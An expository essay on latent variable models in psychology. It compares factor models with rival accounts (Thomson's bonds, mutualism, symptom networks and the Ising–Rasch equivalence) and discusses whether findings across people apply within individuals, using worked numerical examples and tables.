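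In the simplest case, two profiles can produce the same correlations as one factor. The derivation of the earlier one-factor model, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, required η to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but did not require it to be continuous. If half the population has a value of +1 and the other half has −1, item 1 averages 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other, and item 2 averages 0.7 and −0.7. The correlation between the items is still 0.56. Similarly, three profiles can replace two factors, because three points that are not in a line define a two-dimensional plane, and six profiles can replace five factors.

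Personality psychologists commonly describe people by five factors, the "Big Five", which include extraversion. The covariances that factor analysis uses would not distinguish five dimensions on which everyone differs by degree from six types of people who differ in kind. A psychologist who writes about extraversion as a continuum has therefore assumed that it is one, and cannot cite the fit of the factor model as evidence.

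However, the equivalence covers only means, variances and covariances. In the two-group example with normally distributed errors, a graph of scores on item 1 would have two humps, whereas a normally distributed η would give it one. Item 3 depends less strongly on the latent variable, and its two groups overlap so much that the graph has one hump in either case. Researchers can use the full shape of the scores to look for types, but they need good indicators and need to know that the errors are not producing the shape.

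### Many small causes

From 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that the correlations Spearman had attributed to general intelligence could come from a very large number of small, independent causes, which he called "bonds". A bond might be an inherited trait, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought. Each test uses some of a person's bonds, and two tests correlate because they use some of the same bonds.

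Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives a derivation. Suppose there are N bonds, equally important and independent of each other, and that test i uses each of them with probability pᵢ. It then uses about pᵢN bonds, and shares about pᵢpⱼN of them with test j. Dividing the overlap by the square root of the product of the two tests' totals gives the expected correlation:

rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

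This has the same form as the one-factor model, with √pᵢ as the loading of test i. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and three tests use 640, 490 and 360 of them. The first two tests share about 314 bonds, so their correlation is 314/√(640 × 490) = 0.56. The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42. These are the same correlations as in the three-item example, which the earlier calculation explained by one latent variable. The overlaps in any actual selection of bonds will differ from these expected values, but only slightly when there are many bonds.

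Tredoux objects that a bond in Thomson's model that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has assumed the existence of *g* "piecewise". He also rejects Thomson's claim that the laws of probability alone produce the pattern of correlations, because the pattern depends on assuming that such bonds exist and that each test uses a fixed proportion of them.

The total strength of a person's 1,000 bonds correlates with the first test at 640/√(1,000 × 640), or 0.8, which is exactly the test's loading on the general factor. Holding the total fixed also removes the expected correlations between the tests. Thomson's model therefore does contain a general quantity, but that quantity is a composite of the bonds and has no effect of its own on the tests. If schooling strengthened fifty bonds, it would improve only the tests that used some of them, whereas an increase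 in Spearman's *g* should improve every test that loads on it. *Measuring mental capacity*, which develops a modern version of Thomson's model, describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of how the brain works.

Body measurements show how a factor can summarise measurements without causing them. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle (2024) analysed 19 measurements of size from the United States Air Force. He found a general factor above several narrower ones, much like the structure he found in 16 ability items. The general factor is best described as physical size, but a man's size does not cause the length of his arms, because arm length is part of his size. Growth hormone or childhood nutrition may well affect many parts of the body at once, but we would have to study growth to learn that.

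Researchers might be able to distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's by using more than correlations. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of research notes last updated in 2025, suggests looking at the scores people would get without noise. If a single factor determines the scores on three tests, these scores should all lie along a line, whereas with more bonds than tests they could lie anywhere. The suggestion would need refining, because Spearman also allowed each test its own specific factor, which would move people off the line too if it were stable. Stable influences specific to one test or question appear to be common. In data that Revelle examined, nine questions about impulsivity correlated with each other at only 0.11 on average, but answers to the same question several weeks apart correlated at 0.52.

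### Two causes that come to look like one

VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, considered latent variables that, unlike Thomson's bonds, affect each other. Suppose that anxiety and depression are two distinct conditions, each with its own questionnaire items, and that each makes the other worse over time. Researchers typically give the questionnaire only once (a single wave of data). VanderWeele and Batty proved that under certain conditions one factor will be enough to account for the answers.

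A factor analysis can find one factor even when two variables produced the data. Suppose a person's anxiety at each step is 0.8 times her previous anxiety plus 0.2 times her previous depression, and her depression follows the same rule in reverse. If she starts with an anxiety of 2 and a depression of 0, she will have 1.6 and 0.4 after one step, and 1.08 and 0.92 after five. The gap shrinks by 40 per cent at each step while the average stays at 1, so her anxiety and depression eventually become practically equal. People still differ from each other, but a single number now describes each person, and a factor analysis of all the items will find one factor. The same thing happens with any number of latent variables if each raises all the others and the process settles in the same way.

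VanderWeele and Batty apply this argument to the dispute over whether anxiety and depression scales measure distinct conditions. Lisa Feldman concluded in 1993 that self-report scales for the two may be better thought of as measures of general negative mood. In 2013 Norton and colleagues combined 28 samples that had completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, found a strong general factor, and recommended using the scale to measure general distress. But longitudinal studies have found that people with anxiety are more likely to have depression later, and vice versa. If these effects are causal, data collected at a single time might well show one factor even if the two conditions are distinct, so the factor analyses don't settle whether they are.

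The proof assumes that the effects of outside disturbances, such as losing a job or recovering from an illness, fade away over time. VanderWeele and Batty admit that this will not always be realistic, but they think it may be roughly right for people in mid-life whose levels of distress are fairly stable. Suppose instead that new, independent disturbances of constant size keep arriving, and that anxiety and depression each carry over 0.6 of their own previous level and 0.2 of the other's. The correlation between them then settles at 0.40, and a test on a large enough sample would reject a one-factor model. VanderWeele and Batty say it is unclear how often the problem they describe affects the scales that psychologists actually use.

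In VanderWeele and Batty's models, finding two factors in a single wave of data is still evidence against there being only one. But VanderWeele (2024), in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, warns of the opposite error, in which a factor analysis suggests two factors when there is only one latent variable. This can happen if some items distinguish mainly between people at the low end of the variable and others between people at the high end. Questionnaires that mix positively and negatively worded items may have this problem, and he gives optimism and pessimism as a possible example. Collecting at least two waves of data should help to separate causal effects from overlap in what the items measure, although VanderWeele and Batty say the methods for doing this need more work.

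### Scores that a true model leaves open

Even if none of these rivals is correct and the one-factor model is true, the model does not determine anyone's value on the latent variable. Statisticians call this factor indeterminacy. The model explains three observed scores with four unobserved quantities, η and the three errors, so a person's scores cannot determine all four.

For the items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the best weighted sum had a squared correlation of 0.77 with η. This figure, the squared multiple correlation or R², follows from the loadings:

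R² = S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of λᵢ² / (1 − λᵢ²) over the items

Here S is 1.78 + 0.96 + 0.56 = 3.30, so the items account for 3.30/4.30, or 76.7 per cent, of the variance of η. The other 23.3 per cent comes from a remainder that is uncorrelated with every item. The model determines the size of this remainder but not which people have a positive one.

One can therefore construct two sets of scores using any variable s that has a variance of 0.233 and is uncorrelated with the items. In the first set, each person's score is the value predicted from her answers plus s. In the second, it is the same prediction minus s. Both sets have a variance of 1, correlate with the items at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and leave errors that are uncorrelated with each other and with the factor. Both therefore satisfy the model's equations for η equally well, but the correlation between them is only about 0.53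 (0.767 − 0.233, or 2R² − 1).

The two versions can give the same person very different scores. The standard deviation of s is 0.48, so a woman whose answers predict a score of 1.0 might have 1.48 in one version and 0.52 in the other. With three items, each with a loading of 0.5, R² is 0.5, and the two sets of scores can be uncorrelated.

A realist can reasonably reply that a person has one true score, which the items don't reveal. But many variables satisfy the model's equations, so the realist still needs a way to say which of them the score belongs to.

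Adding items narrows the choice, because each one increases S. With ten items that have loadings of 0.7, the minimum correlation between the two sets is 0.81, and with forty it is 0.95. Since the items' errors are independent, they increasingly cancel out in the weighted sum, and the part of η that the sum misses shrinks towards zero. But this works only if the new items depend on the same latent variable as the old ones. A psychologist cannot work out which items would do so from the fit of the original three, so she has to rely on some idea of what the test measures.

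### What fit rules out

Realists can fairly say that underdetermination is not special to psychology. Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's could both account for the positions of the planets reasonably well. Galileo's observation that Venus goes through a full set of phases ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement. Tycho Brahe's, in which the sun goes round the earth and the other planets go round the sun, fit the phases too and survived until there was other evidence against it. The planets had a real arrangement even while the evidence could not settle which one it was.

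Fitting a model can also help test a theory, because the model may not fit. According to the essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Spearman's original theory failed in this way. He had supposed that mental tests would be uncorrelated after controlling for general intelligence. His own data roughly agreed, but larger and more varied sets of tests showed correlations that one general factor could not explain. Later psychologists added more factors and kept *g* as the leading one.

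The essay also shows why a large leading factor is much weaker evidence than a one-factor model that fits. Any group of variables that all correlate positively must have a leading factor on which they all load positively. In a thousand sets of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average, compared with about a third for typical intelligence tests. In one set, the first and fifth tests had loadings of 0.78 and 0.67. If one factor explained all the correlations, these two tests should have correlated at 0.52, but they correlated at 0.24. With 1,000 simulated people, that gap is far too large to be chance, so a test of fit would have rejected the one-factor model even though the factor accounted for an impressive share of the variance.

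When a demanding model fits, the result is evidence against every process that would have produced a different pattern, but it cannot favour one process over another that would have produced the same pattern. If Spearman's and Thomson's models make a set of correlations equally probable, observing those correlations does not support either model over the other. Some models in which symptoms cause each other directly are also statistically equivalent to latent variable models, so fit cannot distinguish between them either.

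Evidence from outside the test helps to decide between rival models only if they predict different results. Jensen (1986) defended the reality of *g* by citing its correlations with the heritability of test scores, electrical responses in the brain and reaction times on very simple tasks, though he conceded that its causal nature had not been established. These correlations, if they hold up, are good evidence that *g* is more than an artefact of factor analysis. But the many separate bonds in Thomson's model could also be heritable, which would make their total heritable too, and *g, a Statistical Myth* rejects heritability as a way of telling the two accounts apart. A realist about *g* needs a result that would differ if Thomson were right, such as the effect of training on tests that people had not practised.

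## Symptoms that cause one another

A patient who sleeps badly for several weeks is likely to become tired, and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate. She may fall behind at work, feel low and start to blame herself. She would then have five of the nine DSM symptoms of major depression, including a core symptom, and qualify for the diagnosis. But each symptom came from the one before it, not from an underlying depression. According to the network theory of mental disorders, the main rival to the common-cause view, disorders in general arise from symptoms that cause one another in this way.

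*Comorbidity* (2010), by Angélique Cramer, Denny Borsboom and colleagues, used network theory to explain why so many patients qualify for two diagnoses at once. If depression and generalized anxiety disorder are latent variables, researchers must explain the overlap by a relation between those variables. On the network view, symptoms of one disorder cause symptoms of the other. For example, *A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems* mentions links between the poor sleep and fatigue of depression and the worry and poor concentration of anxiety. This view still allows a boundary between the two disorders. Fried's *new network paper on comorbidity between mood and anxiety disorders* describes a large clinical sample in which depression and anxiety symptoms formed somewhat distinct clusters.

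Borsboom (2017) developed the idea into a set of principles in *A network theory of mental disorders*. In a commentary with the same title, Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) explain that, under this theory, a disorder is related to its symptoms as a whole is to its parts. Depression would not cause insomnia, just as a forest doesn't cause its trees. A clinician would have to treat the symptoms or the links between them, because there would be no separate underlying disorder to treat.

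The links can also form loops. *Perceived Causal Networks* (Andreasson, Schenström and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a parent whose newborn disrupts her sleep. Lack of sleep takes away her pleasure in things, she begins to feel worthless, and feeling worthless keeps her awake. She may then stay depressed even after the baby starts sleeping through the night.

### A simulated depression

People may differ in how strongly their symptoms affect each other. One person feels tired after a single bad night, another only after four in a row. In *Major depression as a complex dynamic system*, Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016) proposed that strong links between symptoms make a person vulnerable to depression, and used a simulation to test the proposal.

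They began with interviews of 8,973 twins about 14 symptoms, which are the DSM criteria with the compound ones split up. From these data they estimated a threshold bᵢ for each symptom and a weight wᵢⱼ for each pair. In the simulation, a symptom X is either on (1) or off (0), and at each step it receives activation from the symptoms that were on at the step before:

Aᵢ = c × (wᵢ₁X₁ + wᵢ₂X₂ + … + wᵢ₁₄X₁₄)

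P(symptom i is on) = 1 / (1 + e^(bᵢ − Aᵢ))

The constant c strengthens or weakens all the links together. Suppose that fatigue has a threshold of 4 and two neighbours, each with a weight of 3. When c is 1, the chance of fatigue is 2 per cent with neither neighbour on, 27 per cent with one and 88 per cent with both. Halving c reduces the chance to 8 per cent with one neighbour on and 27 per cent with both, so fatigue will usually go away even if both neighbours persist.

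Cramer and colleagues ran the full network for 10,000 steps at each of three values of c. With c at 0.8, up to seven symptoms appeared at once and then cleared without outside help. With c at 1.1, more symptoms appeared, but the system still recovered quickly. With c at 2, the system soon entered a depressed state and stayed there.

They then added a stress term to every symptom's activation and slowly raised and lowered it. In the weakly linked network, the number of symptoms rose and fell smoothly. The strongly linked network jumped from almost no symptoms to almost all of them when stress reached about 2, and did not jump back until stress had fallen to about −4. This lag, which physicists call hysteresis, would explain why solving the marital problems that set off an episode may not be enough to end it. Cramer and colleagues also concluded that depression could be a distinct condition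 in people with strong links and a matter of degree in people with weak ones.

The simulation shows that symptoms causing one another could produce lasting depression, but not that this happens in real patients. When the weights estimated from the twins were multiplied by 1.1, the setting closest to the original estimates, the system recovered quickly. Depression became permanent only when the weights were doubled. At its worst, the simulated patient had all 14 symptoms at once, including both weight loss and weight gain, and both sleeping too little and sleeping too much. The model also doesn't specify what the links between symptoms consist of. Cramer and colleagues admit that nobody knows for certain, but reply that they could reproduce familiar features of depression, such as spontaneous recovery, without knowing.

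### Abilities that help each other

Han van der Maas and colleagues had proposed a similar account of intelligence in 2006. In their mutualism model, abilities start out separate and help each other develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading adds to her vocabulary. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) reports that the model reproduces the positive correlations between mental tests, and with them a general factor, although it has no variable for general intelligence.

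A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose that each of four abilities settles at a level equal to its own independent resources, K, plus 0.2 times the sum of the other three:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), and likewise for x₂, x₃ and x₄

If the four K's are uncorrelated and vary equally, solving the equations gives a correlation of 0.67 between every pair of abilities. A one-factor model with four loadings of 0.82 fits these correlations perfectly. A one-factor model of four tests could have failed to fit, so a psychologist might easily take the fit as support for *g*.

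An intervention shows the difference. Raising K₁ by 1 raises the first ability by 1.25 and each of the others by 0.42. If a common cause had produced the correlations, extra training in one ability would not have changed the others.

### From a network to a latent variable

Network researchers often use a model that physicists devised for magnets, the Ising model. Each particle in a piece of iron points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. For symptoms, let xᵢ be +1 if symptom i is present and −1 if it is absent. The probability of a whole pattern of symptoms is then:

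P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

The first sum runs over symptoms and the second over pairs of symptoms. A positive τᵢ (tau) makes symptom i more likely to be present, and a positive ωᵢⱼ (omega) makes symptoms i and j more likely to match. Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Epskamp and colleagues analyse a chain of three variables, which we can call insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration. Every τ is −0.1, both links in the chain have an ω of 0.5, and there is no direct link between insomnia and poor concentration. The most probable pattern is no symptoms, at 35 per cent, followed by all three, at 19 per cent. Insomnia and poor concentration are associated: 54 per cent of people who concentrate poorly have insomnia, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. But among people with fatigue, 69 per cent have insomnia whether they concentrate well or badly. If a common cause produced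 all three symptoms, insomnia and poor concentration would normally still be associated among people with fatigue, unless fatigue measured that cause perfectly.

A missing link can therefore be evidence against a single latent variable. But there is no such evidence if every symptom has an equal, positive link to every other. Kruis and Maris (2016) show in *Three representations of the Ising model* that such a network is mathematically the same as the Rasch model.

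The proof begins with the sum of the x's, S. Squaring S produces 2xᵢxⱼ for each pair, plus n, the number of symptoms, because every xᵢ² is 1. The pairwise part of the Ising model can therefore be written as ωS²/2, apart from a constant that Z absorbs:

P(x) ∝ exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + ωS²/2)

The square is what ties the symptoms together. The mathematician Mark Kac saw that one can remove it with an identity about the normal distribution. In one form, with φ(θ) for the standard normal density, the identity is:

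exp(a²/2) = ∫ exp(aθ) φ(θ) dθ

Putting √ω × S in place of a gives:

P(x) ∝ ∫ exp(Σ xᵢ(τᵢ + √ω θ)) φ(θ) dθ

S now appears only to the first power, so for any fixed θ the exponential splits into one factor for each symptom. The symptoms are then independent given θ, which is local independence, and each has the probability:

P(symptom i is present | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(τᵢ + √ω θ)))

This is the Rasch formula, with 2√ω θ as the person's ability and −2τᵢ as the item's difficulty. Suppose that three symptoms have τ = 0 and links of 0.25. Both models then predict that 24 per cent of people will have all three symptoms, compared with 12.5 per cent if the symptoms were unrelated. They also predict the same frequency for every other pattern of symptoms, so a larger sample cannot distinguish between them.

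The algebra also shows that θ can be a variable constructed from the symptoms after the fact. For a person with a given set of symptoms, θ is normally distributed with a mean of √ω × S and a variance of 1. One could therefore simulate a network with no common cause, multiply each person's S by √ω, add random noise, and call the result θ. Among people with the same θ, the symptoms would be exactly independent, so θ would pass the test that psychometricians associate with a common cause.

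The distribution of θ across people isn't exactly normal, because converting to the Rasch formula changes its shape. If every τ is zero, the distribution has one peak when ω is below 1/n and two when ω is above 1/n. A network of strongly linked symptoms can therefore look like a latent variable that divides people into two groups, while a network with weaker links can look like a continuum.

Networks with unequal or missing links also have equivalent latent variable models, but these usually need more latent variables. The chain of three symptoms matches a model with two latent variables. One raises all three symptoms, and the other raises insomnia but lowers poor concentration. A researcher can therefore reject a one-factor model because it fits poorly, but the poor fit doesn't show that the symptoms cause each other.

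Kruis and Maris add selection as a third explanation. Unrelated symptoms will correlate in a sample that favours people with nearly all of them or hardly any, as can happen when a study compares severely ill patients with healthy volunteers. They conclude that these are three interpretations of one model, and find the network interpretation of depression closer to what we see in life. That may be so, but it is a judgement about plausibility, and a network's fit to questionnaire data gives it no further support.

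### What studies of patients have found

Most network studies question many people once and estimate partial correlations, the associations between pairs of symptoms after controlling for all the others. In *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, de Boer, de Bruin and colleagues (2021) point out that a partial correlation may help to predict a symptom without revealing its cause, just as a barometer predicts a storm. Methods for inferring causal direction from such data exist, but they assume no unmeasured common causes and no feedback loops. Feedback loops are central to network theory, so these methods rule out in advance part of what they would need to test.

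The theory also predicts that people with stronger links between symptoms will become depressed more easily and relapse more often. Cramer and colleagues cite studies in which patients' symptoms were more strongly connected than those of healthy people or patients in remission. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a common cause would produce the same difference if the healthy group varied less in how depressed they were. Two symptoms with loadings of 0.7 correlate at 0.49. In a group where the latent variable has a quarter of the variance, they correlate at 0.19, even though depression affects them in the same way. A better test would be to measure the links in each person first and then see who relapses.

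Intensive time-series studies come closer to observing how symptoms affect one another. Patients typically report their symptoms five to ten times a day for a few weeks, and researchers test whether one symptom predicts a change in another at the next report. Andreasson and colleagues call the clinical results promising but note that the method can miss some effects. Rumination may sadden someone within minutes, while inactivity may take weeks to cause fatigue, and reports every few hours will miss both. If a man stays at home to avoid anxiety, the anxiety never appears in his reports. Cramer and colleagues also mention a study of one patient whose ratings became more alike from one moment to the next before a sudden relapse into depression, as they do in the simulation just before a jump, though a single patient is weak evidence.

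Andreasson and colleagues asked patients directly what caused their problems, using an online questionnaire in which patients choose their problems from a list and divide up the causes of each one in percentages. Of the 14 pairs of patients and therapists who joined the study, the analysis left out nine because their questionnaires were incomplete. Two of the remaining five patients described the loops that the theory predicts. One of them, Alba, chose 18 problems and, on average, attributed 82 per cent of the cause of each to the others. Her network centred on a loop of exhaustion, inactivity and weight gain. In an earlier study of 231 people, the results were fairly stable when respondents repeated the questionnaire immediately. But patients can be consistently wrong about causes, and nobody had checked the answers against experiments.

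Researchers could test whether symptoms cause one another by changing one symptom and measuring whether others change. If insomnia contributes to feelings of worthlessness, treating the insomnia should reduce those feelings, whereas if both have a common cause, the treatment should improve only sleep. Epskamp and colleagues consider this one of the best ways to tell the models apart. But it is hard to find a treatment that acts on sleep alone. de Boer and colleagues describe a peer support group that encourages people to take their medication but also gives them company and things to do. If their mood improves, the medication may not be the reason. A kind and attentive sleep therapist creates the same problem. When the theory was new, Fleeson, Furr and Arnold (2010), in *An agenda for symptom-based research*, called for evidence that symptoms have causal power, which none of the questionnaire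 networks can provide.

### Unstable links, overlapping items and missing causes

Estimated networks may not be reliable even as descriptions. In *Bridging Perspectives*, Tomba and Tomei (2024) report steady growth in the number of network studies and doubts about their statistical robustness. A network of 14 symptoms has 91 possible links. Because there are so many, researchers commonly use methods that shrink weak links to zero, and their choice of method affects which links remain.

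Some disagreement between studies is unavoidable. With 500 people and 14 symptoms, a partial correlation must be at least about 0.09 to be statistically significant. A link whose true strength is 0.09 will appear in about half of such studies, so two such studies will disagree about it about half the time. Strong links should reappear much more consistently. Whether a network "replicates" depends a good deal on whether one compares its overall pattern or its individual links. A therapist choosing which symptom to treat needs to know the individual links.

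Overlapping questions cause a different problem, which a larger sample does not solve. Suppose a questionnaire asks people whether they feel sad and whether they feel down. The two answers correlate at 0.9 with each other, and each correlates at 0.5 with fatigue. Controlling for "down" reduces the correlation between "sad" and fatigue to 0.13, while the two near-synonyms remain very strongly linked only because they mean nearly the same thing. Tomba and Tomei warn that such redundancy distorts estimates of which symptoms matter most. Researchers can merge questions that are obviously alike, but depressed mood and loss of pleasure are harder to judge. If they are partly the same thing, an experiment can't change one without changing the other.

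The networks also leave out much of what affects people. According to Jones and colleagues, Borsboom's theory allows for factors that aren't symptoms in three ways. Such a factor may start the process from outside, as a bereavement does, or be part of what a symptom consists of, or be part of how one symptom leads to another. Jones and colleagues think some causes fit none of these roles. For example, a person with panic disorder may take a racing heart as a sign that she is dying. That belief connects her symptoms, but panic attacks also strengthen it, so it belongs in the network as its own component. They propose including beliefs, behaviour and biological measures wherever there is evidence that these play a causal role.

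This seems a clear improvement, though it makes the theory less distinctive. If a network can contain anything, it could contain a brain process that causes most of the symptoms, and that process would be a common cause. The environment also raises a question about where a disorder ends. Borsboom and his co-authors have argued that excessive gambling leads to debt only because roulette tables and similar arrangements exist, so the environment can be part of the disorder. de Boer and colleagues find that network theorists sometimes treat the environment as a cause of disorders and sometimes as a component. They suggest a network with several layers, which would separate symptoms from the environment but let each affect the other.

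### Combining the two models

Symptoms can share a common cause and also cause one another. An illness might cause both fatigue and low mood in a patient whose insomnia adds to the fatigue. *Extending the network perspective on comorbidity* (2010), a commentary on the original paper, already proposed adding latent causes to the network. Young (2015), in *Causality in Psychiatry*, outlined a hybrid in which interacting symptoms give rise to a higher-level state that then affects them. For example, someone who comes to think of herself as depressed may interpret an ordinary bad night's sleep as a symptom and worry about it.

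In a statistical hybrid, a latent variable explains most of the correlations between symptoms, and direct links between symptoms explain the rest. If the loadings of insomnia and fatigue imply a correlation of 0.42 and the observed correlation is 0.55, a direct link can account for the difference. But nine symptoms have only 36 correlations, and a network with all 36 links can reproduce them without a latent variable. To estimate nine loadings as well, the researcher has to assume that many of the links are absent. The data then support the hybrid only to the extent that the researcher has independent reasons for that assumption.

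More recent work has shifted towards change over time. *A Dynamical Systems View of Psychiatric Disorders* (2024) treats health and disorder as alternative stable states. It cites ecological restoration, where a short intervention can have lasting effects if it tips an ecosystem into another state. The review argues that methods already tested on other complex systems may help psychiatrists measure how resilient a state is. This research doesn't require symptoms to be the system's only components, and it could continue even if Borsboom's original principles proved too narrow.

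### Whether a network state is real

Epskamp and colleagues regard the latent variables that emerge from a network as by-products and think it is a mistake to treat them as causes. But their comparison with magnetism suggests that the network's state may be real and have effects. A magnet is just a piece of iron whose particles have mostly lined up, yet it is real and can pick up a nail.

If symptoms are strongly linked, depression could be real as a state of the symptom network. In Cramer and colleagues' simulation, a strongly linked network at a stress level of 0 could be either depressed or well, depending on whether stress had been rising or falling. Two people with the same links, thresholds and present circumstances could therefore differ, with one depressed and the other well. That difference would exist whether or not anyone gave them a questionnaire, and it would affect how they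 felt the next day. A realist could reasonably call the depressed state of the network depression, but it would not be the common cause in the reflective model, because it consists of the symptoms and can't produce them at the same moment.

Realism about depression has less support when the causal links between symptoms are weak. If symptoms come and go with stress and nothing sustains them, "depressed" may only mean having many of them. Depression could therefore be a distinct state in some people but not in others.

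A single number probably couldn't describe the state either. If all links are equal, whether a person will be tired tomorrow depends, in the network, only on how many other symptoms she has. If the links are unequal, two people with five symptoms each can have quite different prospects. De Boer and colleagues ask how such varied combinations of symptoms could all constitute the same disorder, and Hood and Lovett (2010), in *Network models of psychopathology and comorbidity*, see practical and conceptual difficulties when each person's network has its own structure. A network theorist could answer that patients share a set of possible links even when different symptoms are active. The twin interviews can't establish that, because Cramer and colleagues estimated the links from differences between thousands of people and then treated them as causes within a single imaginary patient.

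## Differences between people and processes within one person

Psychologists also infer a cause inside one person from differences between people when they say that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. Borsboom and colleagues, who use this example, argue that the usual evidence doesn't support this inference. That evidence comes from testing many people once, so it shows how they differ from each other. A variable that accounts for these differences need not exist as a cause inside any of them.

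### What a probability of 0.70 means

Suppose that John's intelligence is two standard deviations below average, and that a model gives him a probability of 0.70 of answering "2 + 2 = ?" correctly. In 1990, the statistician Paul Holland distinguished two readings of such a probability. On the stochastic subject reading, John would answer correctly 70 per cent of the time if he could face the question afresh many times. On the repeated sampling reading, 70 per cent of the people at John's level of intelligence would be certain to answer correctly, and the other 30 per cent would be certain to fail. Chance then enters only when a psychologist draws someone from this group, and the model does not specify whether John would succeed or fail.

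Both readings predict the same test results, and local independence holds in the group under either one. Suppose 1,000 people at John's level answer two such questions. If each person has an independent 70 per cent chance of getting each question right, about 490 will get both right. The same number will get both right if the group instead consists of 490 people who are certain to answer both correctly, 210 who can answer only the first, 210 who can answer only the second and 90 who can answer neither.

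To apply the model to John, a psychologist has to assume local homogeneity, meaning that the model takes the same form within each person as it does across people. Ellis and Van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that this does not follow from the model's other assumptions. Testing the assumption would require asking John the same question repeatedly and wiping his memory each time, because otherwise his later answers would depend on his earlier ones. Borsboom and colleagues call the connection between the model across people and the model within a person "little more than an article of faith".

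### Causes of differences and causes of answers

Borsboom and colleagues accept that a latent variable can cause differences between people. If one group is more intelligent than another, the difference exists before the test and is associated with a difference in average scores, and without it the average scores would be equal. These conditions satisfy most theories of causation. But they deny that this shows that a person's intelligence produces that person's answers.

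They imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This explains his answer without mentioning general intelligence. One could use "intelligence" as shorthand for whatever process led to the answer, but that process probably differs from person to person. Two equally intelligent people may fail the same item because one forgets the pattern and the other can't picture a shape rotating. By contrast, the same physical process underlies every thermometer reading.

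Borsboom and colleagues also argue that a person's position on the latent variable is constant in the standard model and so cannot be a cause, because causes must vary together with their effects. This argument seems weaker. A man born colour-blind fails the same colour test every time because he is colour-blind, even though his colour blindness never varies. We can say so because we know how the eye works and can infer that he would pass with normal cones. They allow something similar for height, since platform shoes would help Einstein reach a high shelf just as being a taller man would. Nobody has comparable knowledge about intelligence, so we lack evidence that it acts as a cause within Einstein, but it still could.

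### Three kinds of construct

Borsboom and colleagues classify constructs by how differences between people relate to changes within each person:

- A **locally homogeneous** construct has the same structure within each person as between people. Arousal may be an example, if a person's calm and excited hours differ in the same way as calm and excited people do.
- A **locally heterogeneous** construct has different structures in different people. Distress might be a single dimension in one patient, while in another anxiety and low mood rise and fall separately.
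- A **locally irrelevant** construct distinguishes people but does no work inside anyone. Borsboom and colleagues put highly stable traits here, and extraversion would be one if a person's answers varied over time only through error.

A stable trait can still have a cause inside the person, as colour blindness does, so a lack of change over time doesn't by itself make a trait locally irrelevant. Borsboom and colleagues also admit, with some embarrassment, that psychologists do not know which class intelligence, attitudes or personality traits belong to.

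If a construct is locally irrelevant, they suggest that a realist should regard it as an emergent property of the population. Income inequality, for example, is a property of a country and not of any single citizen. Depression could likewise be a real property of a population without being something that an individual patient has.

A study of many people at one time would probably not reveal local heterogeneity, in which the structure underlying scores over time differs from person to person. The psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues simulated people whose scores over time followed different models, some with one factor, some with two, and so on. When they analysed everyone's scores from a single time, a model with one or two factors fitted excellently, even when most of the individuals had a different structure.

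### Ergodicity

Molenaar used the mathematical theory of ergodic processes to state when findings about groups apply to individuals. A process is ergodic if it is stationary, meaning its average, variability and dependence on the past don't change over time, and if every person follows the same process. MATILDA's *Ergodicity*, a page from Utrecht University, explains that a person's average over time will then equal the population's average at any one time, and the correlation between two variables will be the same within a person as across the population. This condition is very strict. Cheerfulness, for example, violates it if some people are usually more cheerful than others.

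Suppose three patients rate their agitation and fatigue from 0 to 10 on three days. Each cell below gives agitation first and fatigue second.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Ben | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 |
| Carla | 9, 7 | 7, 9 | 8, 8 |

Across the patients, the two symptoms have a correlation of 1.00 on Monday and 0.84 on each of the other days. Within each patient, the correlation is −1. A researcher who collected ratings on only one day could reasonably conclude that Carla is both more agitated and more tired than Anna because her condition is more severe. But severity that raises both symptoms can't explain why Anna is less tired on the days when she is more agitated.

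Reversals like this also happen outside invented data. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example about typing from Ellen Hamaker. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* (2020) identifies shared resources as the main theoretical reason ergodicity can fail. For example, people with a lot of free time may read more and exercise more than busy people, but when any one person spends an hour running, she has an hour less for reading.

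### Studies that compare the two levels

Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six sets of data in which people had provided repeated measurements. In one of them, 43 people with depression, generalized anxiety disorder or both, and 35 healthy volunteers, rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. For each of 78 occasions, Fisher and colleagues calculated the correlation across people, and for each person they calculated the correlation across occasions. The averages were:

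| Pair of symptoms | Across people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Low mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The correlation between low mood and worry within each person ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. Some researchers have cited the strong correlation across people as a reason to put depression and generalized anxiety disorder in the same class of disorders. Part of that correlation probably comes from combining patients with healthy volunteers, because the two groups differ on almost every symptom.

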